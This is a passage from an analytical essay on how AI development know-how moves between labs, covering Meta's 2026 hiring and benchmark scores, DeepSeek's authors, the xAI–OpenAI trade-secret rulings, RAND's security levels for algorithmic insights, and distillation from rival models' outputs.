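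But this research had been available for months or years, and the rush of reasoning models came only after the announcement, which is some evidence that the news itself mattered. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put much more effort into trying. DeepSeek's early experiments show why such confidence could be valuable. Reinforcement learning repeatedly failed to improve the AIME scores of the lab's smaller models, and only larger models made substantial gains. A group that didn't know the method could work might well have stopped at the small models. Guo and colleagues don't say what kept them going, though, so this is a guess about their motives.

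No one could learn from the announcement which version of the idea to try. Qin and colleagues read the same announcement as DeepSeek and spent their first weeks on tree search. DeepSeek also tried tree search, but had the resources to abandon it and train very large models in a different way.

The method also turned out to be simple. Its central idea is to reward correct final answers and let the model work out how to reach them. Yu and colleagues' first run used little more than this idea and the published formula, and it raised a base model's AIME score from near zero to 30%. They had to rediscover other details, which added another 20 points, but they did so within about two months. I therefore think simplicity explains more of the speed than the news does, at least after January 2025. However, the method helped most with a strong base model, and only some groups had one or could download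 one. DeepSeek also found that smaller models learned more from R1's outputs than from their own reinforcement learning.

There is little evidence about the role of personal contact. Epoch AI lists gossip and job changes among the ways that know-how can spread between labs, but documents no case for reasoning models. Its writer has heard that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and finds this believable, but no document or named source supports it. Even if it is true, it doesn't show how Anthropic rebuilt the method, or that the result was as good as o1. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the gap between the companies would have been longer than two weeks.

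For R1, DeepSeek credits the main steps to members of its own team. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding final answers leads to long reasoning, and Zhibin Gou proposed the high clipping limit. This is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek needed a recruit from OpenAI, but the team could still have learned something useful from a conversation with someone outside the company.

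## How Meta and DeepSeek staffed their labs, and what followed

If much of the know-how for building language models stays in people's heads, a company that has fallen behind should be able to catch up by hiring its rivals' researchers. Meta tried this in 2025. A few months earlier, DeepSeek had come close to the leading American labs with a team whose members mostly had no record of studying or working outside China.

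### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, and critics widely panned them (Fortune, 2026). That summer the company set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other AI companies. Meta recruited Wang as part of a deal for a stake in Scale AI. The stake cost $14.3 billion, according to Lushbinary's *Meta Muse Spark Developer Guide*.

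Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named eleven further recruits in a memo to staff at the end of June 2025. Seven had been at OpenAI, and others came from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Fortune reports that Meta has spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the lab, a figure that doesn't separate salaries from computers. Several of the recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

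The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after starting work. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model 52 points on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 at release.

The jump from 18 for Llama 4 to 52 for Muse Spark exaggerates what the new staff achieved. Llama 4 answered questions directly, while Muse Spark is a reasoning model. By March 2025 anyone could read how to train a reasoning model, so Meta could have gained some of the 34 points without hiring anybody.

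The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one scale, can be used to estimate roughly how many months Meta was behind. The best models gained about 15 points a year on it from April 2024 to early 2026, or 1.25 points a month. Meta was five months behind in July 2024, with its old staff, and 19.5 months behind in February 2026. Llama 4 was ten months old by then and Meta had released nothing newer, so the model must have been nine or ten months behind when it came out. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* puts the top model at 158, four points higher, which leaves Muse Spark about three months behind. This comparison is approximate because the earlier figures measure the distance from the general trend rather than from the single best model.

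Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark by September, and a new flagship, Muse Wonder, in October. These are the scores of its best model on the Intelligence Index at four dates, with the highest score at the time and a Chinese model for comparison:

| Date | Meta's best model | Highest score | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, 52 | 57 | GLM-5.1, below 52 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | 60 | Kimi K3, about 57 |
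| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, 62 | 66 | GLM-5.3, 60 |
| October–November 2026 | Muse Wonder, 44 | 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |

Scores from different rows can't be compared because the tests in the index keep changing. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists the original Muse Spark at 43, nine points lower than in April, although the model was the same.

One way to estimate Meta's lag is to find an older model with the same score in the same row. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already out when the first Muse Spark appeared, so Meta was at least three months behind. In September, the best version of Muse Spark 1.3 matched Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had been at the top of the index on 10 July, so the gap had shrunk to perhaps two months. Only Meta's partners could use that version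 of Muse Spark 1.3 at the time.

The last row is much less favorable to Meta. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* page now gives the model a score of 36, down from 62 in September. Its successor, Muse Wonder, scores 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), 14 points below the October leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Harder tests lower everyone's scores, and Meta's rivals had also released new models. But a company can train its models for the kinds of question that appear in public tests, which may partly explain why Meta appeared so close to its rivals in September.

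Meta's own results suggest the same thing. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Meta's models on tasks that the company targeted in post-training and on tasks that it didn't. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full, the version for subscribers to Meta's coding tool, does better on the other tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records which institution each author belonged to at the time of each publication. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, adding the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4:

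| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 people with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and six of them had since left. In the update, 70% of the people who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in America were no more likely to remain there.

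Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers and then fails to keep them. Their sample can't support this, because it includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, nearly all of whom would be in China. A Chinese student who took a job at Google after her doctorate would not appear in it. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

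The study is more useful for judging how much DeepSeek could have learned from former employees of its American rivals. The 49 people had belonged to 65 American institutions in 26 states, with no more than three people from any one institution. So at most three people in the first study can have a recorded affiliation with any one American AI company. But OpenAlex would miss a job that led to no publications, and frontier labs now publish little about their best models.

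Some of the careers in the data look wrong. DeepSeek authors are listed with current posts at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who built his business in Hangzhou, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, and Peiyi Wang, one of the people DeepSeek credits with the main steps towards R1, as having settled in America. Many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, so the catalogue has probably merged the records of different people. Such mistakes would mostly add foreign experience that the authors never had, so the true share who never left China would be higher than 55%. But someone who studied abroad without publishing anything would wrongly count as having stayed in China.

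Of the 197 people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance. The 31 people who contributed to every paper are a better guide than the full sample to where DeepSeek's technical know-how came from, since nearly all of them are researchers or engineers. In the update, only ten of the 31 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. If the records are right, this core group was more international than the workforce as a whole.

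The core team was also more experienced than press reports of young, untested researchers suggested. In the first study, its members had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed on the safety report for OpenAI's o1. Citations are a crude measure of skill, and people at a secretive company have fewer chances to be cited.

DeepSeek's results came sooner than Meta's recovery. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company was about 12 months behind in December 2024, before it released V3, and less than two months behind in January 2025, after R1. It has since fallen further behind, and in November 2026 its V4.1 Flash model scored 33 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for Muse Wonder. V4.1 Flash was among the best models whose weights anyone could download. The change to private tests had also hurt open-weight models in general, widening their gap with the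 leader from 3 points to 12, according to Artificial Analysis.

### Hiring, compute and data

DeepSeek's case is good evidence that a lab can get within a few months of the frontier without hiring many people from the companies ahead of it. Personal contact may still have been important, because DeepSeek's researchers could have learned a great deal from one another and from colleagues at Chinese universities and companies. The Hoover study would presumably count an internship at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, for instance, as Chinese experience. DeepSeek could also read years of public papers and examine open models, including Meta's.

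It is much harder to say what Meta got for its money, because the company changed nearly everything at once. It rebuilt its training software from scratch and trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It also paid for better data. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare training material for Muse Spark, according to *Life After Llama*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Muse Spark did especially well on health tests, and the physicians are a more obvious explanation for that than the recruits from OpenAI.

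Compute alone probably doesn't explain the recovery. Meta already had far more compute than its Chinese competitors when it trained Llama 4, and the result was still poor. Something else must have been wrong, such as the know-how, the data or the management. New staff could have fixed any of these, but so could the old staff, given another year. They had been only five months behind in 2024, and a company is likely to do better after an unusually bad release, whatever it changes.

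Meta has no true comparison group, but some other companies also closed in on the leaders in 2026. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in July. GLM-5.2's successor was two points behind Meta's best model in September. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was within three points of the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while Meta was nine points behind. Moonshot was still slightly ahead of Meta in the autumn. Zhipu had little compute by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

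So a company could make similar progress in 2026 without a hiring campaign like Meta's. This weakens the case that Meta's recruits were essential, though they may still have helped. The comparison with the Chinese companies is imperfect, because they may have gained know-how more cheaply by training on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of doing.

One way to isolate the effect of hiring is to compare the fields that newcomers joined with the fields they didn't, as Moser and colleagues did for the German chemists. For Meta, this would mean listing what each recruit had worked on and checking whether the company's models improved more in those areas than in areas where it had bought only compute or data.

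The published scores allow a crude version of this test. Zuckerberg's memo describes several of the recruits as having worked on OpenAI's reasoning models or on its systems for images and speech. Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark second of all the models it had tested at understanding images, and found it strong at reasoning. The model was unremarkable at office tasks carried out as an agent, with a rating of 1427 against 1676 for GPT-5.4. This fits the idea that the recruits brought their specialities with them, but such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the results. Meta also improved quickly at office tasks, where its first model had lagged. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Meta's rating on a newer version of the office test rose from 1371 in July to 1631 in August.

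Meta could get a better answer from its own records. It could train two small models, one with the Llama 4 recipe and one with the Muse Spark recipe, using the same compute and text. The difference in their performance would measure the effect of the new know-how without that of the new hardware and data. To find out where the know-how came from, someone would then have to check whether each change came from a recruit, a paper or an experiment at Meta. Collins did much the same with the laser builders.

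For DeepSeek, the equivalent evidence would be dated notes showing where the ideas behind V3 and R1 came from. The company's list of who proposed which ideas helps, but it doesn't include conversations with outsiders or ideas people remembered from previous jobs.

### The founders of Anthropic

Anthropic's founders already knew how to build GPT-3, the model that others were trying to copy. They had left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, less than a year after the GPT-3 paper came out. Among them were Tom Brown, the paper's first author, and Dario Amodei, its last. Several of the other founders, including Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, were also authors.

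By December 2021, Anthropic had published research on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, a little less than a third of GPT-3's size. That was quick for a new company that also had to raise money and set up its computers. But groups without GPT-3's developers were not dramatically slower, since Meta and BigScience had both released models more than three times as large by July 2022.

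The founders' most valuable knowledge may not show up in the dates. They had seen which experiments failed at OpenAI and could avoid repeating them, which would save compute even if it didn't save many months. Anthropic's models now lead the Intelligence Index, but the company has since hired many other people and spent heavily on compute, so the lead is poor evidence about what the founders brought with them.

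### Keeping a team together

Researchers move between the leading labs so often that Axios describes the industry as a single connected ecosystem. In 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Meta had hired the chief executive of another start-up, Safe Superintelligence, in 2025.

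Epoch AI points out that people leave companies with a lot of compute for ones with less, for instance OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but also move the other way, especially from universities to large labs. It therefore doubts that the know-how they carry helps lagging companies much more than leading ones. The leaders can also pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

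Research projects depend on trust and on knowing how a particular team works, and a company loses some of both when people leave. Axios reports that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. In Waldinger's study of German universities, only the loss of a recent co-author made the remaining scientists less productive. If AI labs are similar, losing one person from a close team could do more harm than losing several from elsewhere in the company. A recruit might also be less effective without her old collaborators and software, which is a reason for a lab to hire whole groups.

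DeepSeek seems to have kept its core team together despite the lower pay. The first version of the Hoover study counts 31 people who contributed to all five papers it covers, and the update counts 31 who contributed to all seven. Anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so it looks as if nobody dropped out of this group between early 2025 and April 2026. But the update used a stricter rule for whom to include, and papers can credit people who have already left.

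American labs mostly use money to try to keep researchers, and many researchers want shares in a company before it goes public. An unnamed source told Axios that Amodei was worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Researchers say they also care about how much compute they can use and whether they can pursue their own technical ideas. Some expect AI systems to take over more of their work and want to be paid well while their skills are still scarce.

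A large raise can keep one person, but companies may have to outbid one another repeatedly for the same small group. They can also sue when people leave. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued, alleging that OpenAI used job interviews to get confidential information.

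## What a departing researcher may take

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI recruited eight engineers and executives from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued OpenAI that September, alleging that it had used the hiring to get trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, dismissed the suit in February 2026. She dismissed xAI's rewritten complaint in June, this time without permission to amend. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so her decision is final only in the trial court. Her rulings show how much know-how a researcher can take to a rival before the rival breaks the law.

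### What xAI had to show

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* think AI companies file trade secret suits partly because the law gives AI technology little other protection. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI said it let only a small group see the code of its Grok models and made departing staff certify that they had returned or deleted confidential material.

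Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company is liable if it acquires a trade secret that it knows or should know someone obtained improperly, or if it discloses or uses one without the owner's consent. Because OpenAI was the only defendant in xAI's lawsuit, xAI had to show that OpenAI had done one of these things itself, had encouraged the departing employees to do so, or had benefited when they used xAI's secrets in their new jobs.

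Lin went through the eight people one by one in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which gives her preliminary view from January:

| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why Lin found it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Copied source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and revealed secrets in an interview | He never worked at OpenAI, and nothing suggested that OpenAI had encouraged the copying or knew it was hearing secrets |
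| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and a video of Musk the day after accepting OpenAI's offer | Nothing suggested that he used either at OpenAI |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a certification | People have many reasons to be hostile to a former employer |
| Two employees | Shared information with an unnamed third party | It may not have been a trade secret, and nothing suggested that they shared it as part of their work for OpenAI |
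| One employee | Tried to get access to xAI's information | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Nothing specific | There was nothing to assess |

Lin reached the same result in February. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She added that xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees. xAI had also relied on a message, "nw!", that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li four hours after he downloaded the code. xAI read it as "no way!" and OpenAI as "no worries". *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Lin found even xAI's reading didn't show that OpenAI had asked for the files or seen them.

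### A presentation at a job interview

The complaint that xAI filed after the February dismissal focused on Li's interview. He had worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Grok 4, areas in which xAI said OpenAI was behind. OpenAI usually asks candidates to present a past project, and Li prepared slides about his. According to xAI, the slides covered its training recipes, its most successful methods and the problems it had met. Papers on language models tend to leave these things out, so the talk could have been useful to OpenAI even though Li never worked there.

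In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 15 June 2026), Lin explained why this was still not enough. Employers routinely ask candidates about their work, she wrote, and xAI had no facts to suggest that OpenAI had asked for proprietary methods. If the question alone were enough, any company could be sued for asking about a candidate's last job.

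xAI also had to show that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. It pointed out that the first slide bore the words "confidential material". But Li might have used the slides only as notes, and the interviewers might have thought the label referred to his promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. Nor is everything confidential a trade secret. xAI had not given the court the slides, so Lin couldn't tell how detailed they were. She contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a company allegedly received a technical report with its competitor's name and "Internal Only" on the cover.

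OpenAI would not have been liable even if the interviewers had recognised the secrets. Lin held that a company "acquires" a secret under the act only if it does something to get it, and that merely hearing one doesn't count. She had already told xAI that it should have finished investigating before suing, and she saw no point in letting it amend its complaint again.

None of this shows whether know-how reached OpenAI. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so nobody questioned the interviewers about what they had learned. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that an early victory over Li made xAI's later case harder. A court had barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI then withdrew its offer, so xAI couldn't argue that he had used its secrets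 there.

Tishler, a lawyer, also doubts that outsiders can easily detect the use of a stolen method in an AI system. If a competitor steals a customer list, its salespeople start calling the customers, but a language model trained with a stolen recipe may simply be better, which its maker could have achieved in many other ways.

Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns hardware, but it includes the kind of allegation that xAI's case lacked. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026), Apple claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer directed Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their interviews.

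### General skill and non-compete agreements

A researcher who changes jobs can't leave her skill behind, and trade secret law doesn't require her to. Knowing how to read a loss curve or plan a series of test runs is a general skill, even if she learned it at her employer's expense. An unpublished setting that the employer guards could be a trade secret, even if she carries it in her head instead of in a file.

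Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. A researcher's discovery that a particular kind of tree search doesn't work may be specific enough to be a trade secret, but nobody can sensibly expect her to repeat the failure for her new employer. She could avoid it without telling anyone why, and her former employer would probably never find out.

The federal act still allows a rival to discover a secret independently, or to work it out by studying a product it obtained lawfully. ByteDance and Tsinghua University were acting within these rules when they found their own fixes for the training method behind DeepSeek's R1.

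In many jurisdictions, an employer can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Tishler explains that California rejects this argument, known as inevitable disclosure. A California court rejected it in 2002 because it would in effect turn an employment contract into a non-compete agreement, which bars people from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. California refuses to enforce such agreements. xAI therefore couldn't win just by showing that its former engineers had taken similar jobs at OpenAI.

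English courts are more willing to enforce non-competes. They do so if the clause protects a legitimate business interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

DeepSeek took about four months to match o1 in mathematics, so much of what a researcher remembers about a particular method could be public or out of date by the end of a one-year non-compete. Her general skill should last longer. Trade secret law would let her take that skill to a new employer, but the non-compete delays her from doing so.

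### Files and memory

The law can treat someone who copies files differently, as the criminal case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows. The Wire China reported that prosecutors alleged he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents totaling over 14,000 pages. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

Judge Vince Chhabria later overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. In September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI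 trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

Ding had founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's large-scale computing platform. Nobody could memorise 14,000 pages about such a platform, but a researcher could remember the clipping limit that DeepSeek considered crucial to training R1, because it is a single number. Laws and security measures that stop people from copying files therefore protect large engineering systems much better than small tricks.

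The documents might not have been enough to build a working platform, though. Some of the laser builders Collins studied learned nothing useful from people who had all the details but had never built a laser. Ding's convictions show that he took the files, but they don't show that Zhisuan could have used them.

### What makes an insight easy to leak

Once a rival has learned a stolen technique, a court can punish the theft but can't take back the knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examines what companies would have to do to keep such knowledge from getting out. It defines algorithmic insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" AI systems. The definition covers pretraining, post-training and ways of running a finished model better or more cheaply,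 but excludes trained parameters, raw data and anything already public.

Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks:

- Size. A researcher can explain a short idea in a few sentences, but a complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access. A small team can keep some techniques to itself. Others are useless unless many engineers know them, and every extra person adds to the risk.
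- Medium. The same insight can exist in code, documents, slides and people's memories, and a company has to protect all of them.
- Observability. Outsiders quickly noticed the idea of a reasoning model, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the model's behaviour.

Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is short enough that someone could have given it away in a conversation at a party.

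An insight also loses its value as a secret when a better technique replaces it or another group finds it independently, which can take weeks or years. DeepSeek's clipping limit seems to have lost most of that value within about two months, once ByteDance and Tsinghua could do without it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security to find out which threats matter most. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged which of 44 possible routes attackers of different abilities could use, and how well a company could defend each.

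The experts were most worried about people. Some threats involve deliberate spying, but employees can also give away sensitive information by accident in casual conversations or conference talks, and technical controls can't prevent this on their own. The experts thought that former employees and ordinary lapses in computer security were a risk even when the attacker was an amateur. These are opinions rather than a count of actual leaks, and security specialists may see more danger than others would. But Collins also found that telephone calls and visits had conveyed knowledge that was missing from the laser papers.

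### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend | Very small |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets, with up to $10,000 | Small; teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
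| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and a company's own staff | Noticeable; formal secrecy labels, separate compartments and no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, with up to $10 million | Large; restrictions on travel, remote work, publications and social media |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Very large; isolated sites, government-style vetting and no remote work |

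Level 5 might even require on-site living quarters. Companies could probably start on the first three levels now, but levels 4 and 5 might take years to prepare and need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a level, because the right choice depends on the insight and on who wants it.

All but the lowest level rely on compartments, which limit what any one employee knows. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. Compartments stop know-how from spreading within a company as well as outside it. This is awkward for AI research, which often combines results from several areas. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, noticed the fault in SmolLM3 only because they could compare it with their earlier model. If different people had worked on the two models and couldn't discuss them, the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

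The experts disagreed about how much of this is worthwhile. Most who had worked in intelligence thought advanced physical security was essential against states, while some from conventional computer security doubted that it was worth the money. Measures that would slow research or change a company's culture were especially controversial.

### How much the labs have to hide

The strictest measures make sense only if the labs have secrets valuable enough to justify them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that they do. He expected American labs to be years ahead in algorithms by default, and thought keeping their secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He also believed the labs were protecting those secrets very badly.

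Estimates of past progress make such an advantage conceivable, but only with a long lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes more than two years of progress that nobody else matches, and a hundredfold advantage more than four. DeepSeek caught up with o1 in mathematics far sooner. But Aschenbrenner was largely concerned with future breakthroughs, and a single breakthrough could bring much more progress than an average year.

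A stolen insight is also useful only to a group with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Such a group may gain more from the insight than from a stolen model, because the insight can improve every model it trains afterward.

A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, takes nearly the opposite view, that the labs have few secret techniques. The speed with which rivals matched o1 supports this view, as does the progress Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI made without a hiring campaign like Meta's.

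A lab can have a great deal of unpublished know-how without having a single important secret. The value of that know-how may lie in hundreds of settings, software fixes and failed experiments, each of which looks minor. That would help explain why MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use so much compute for experiments. Some Chinese companies may also have caught up partly by training on the outputs of rivals' models, in which case their progress is weaker evidence that the rivals had few secrets.

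I think the evidence so far favors Redwood's view for any single technique, because rivals have usually found the same technique or a substitute within months. Aschenbrenner's view is more plausible for the whole collection, which a rival can rebuild only by paying for many of the same experiments. This is why the slides that xAI described would have been valuable. A competitor could have learned from them which training methods had worked best and which problems to expect, even though nothing in xAI's description suggests that they contained a single great discovery.

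## Learning from a rival's model outputs

Distillation lets a group copy some of a rival model's abilities without reading a paper or hiring anyone. The word originally had a narrower meaning, but developers now use it for any training on another model's answers.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In the original method, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible output. For a language model, these are the probabilities of each token that could come next. Training adjusts the student to minimise this loss:

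L(θ) = average over t of [ − Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log qₜ(v) ]

- θ stands for the student's parameters, and t numbers the positions in the training text.
- v is a token, and Σᵥ adds up the results for the whole vocabulary, the list of tokens the models can write.
- pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability that v comes next, and qₜ(v) is the student's.
- Each model computes its probabilities from raw scores. A token with score s gets the probability e^(s/T), divided by the sum of that quantity over the vocabulary. T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T gives unlikely tokens more weight, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks them.

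Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and each city is one token. The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The loss is about 0.50, and it falls to a minimum of about 0.38 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns that Canberra is the most likely answer, and also that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

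A customer who pays to use a closed model normally sees only the word "Canberra". Lambert points out that this rules out the original method. But the customer can still train a student on the text, using the ordinary loss for predicting the next token:

L(θ) = average over t of [ − log qₜ(yₜ) ]

Here yₜ is the token the teacher wrote. The teacher samples each token from its probabilities, so over many answers it writes "Canberra" about 90% of the time. When T is 1, the second loss therefore equals the first on average. The text is a noisy sample of the information in the probabilities, so the student needs more examples than it would if it had the probabilities themselves.

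Much of this looser distillation is routine. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its own premium image model into smaller ones, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to begin post-training its Inkling model. That was legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way.

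### What R1's smaller students learned

DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's outputs and released them with R1. These are the scores of four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, as listed by Epoch AI:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
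| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about 7 points of R1 on AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen2.5 model of this size with reinforcement learning, it scored 47%, and the improved recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua reached 50%. So for a model of this size, training on R1's answers produced a higher score than either recipe, but it required R1 to be trained first.

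Smaller student models kept much less of R1's ability on AIME, but even the smallest did well on MATH, an easier mathematics test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but cut it only several-fold for GPQA. It guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is also several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

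DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each:

800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens

This is a tiny amount compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Epoch AI describes these student models as distilled in the original sense, meaning that they were trained on R1's full probabilities. That is probably a mistake, because the examples appear to have been ordinary text. If so, the student models show what a rival could achieve with access only to a model's text output, including its full reasoning.

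### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. These are its claims about each company:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities sought | Evidence for who was responsible |
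|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, data analysis, using a computer, vision | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools | Data attached to the requests, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

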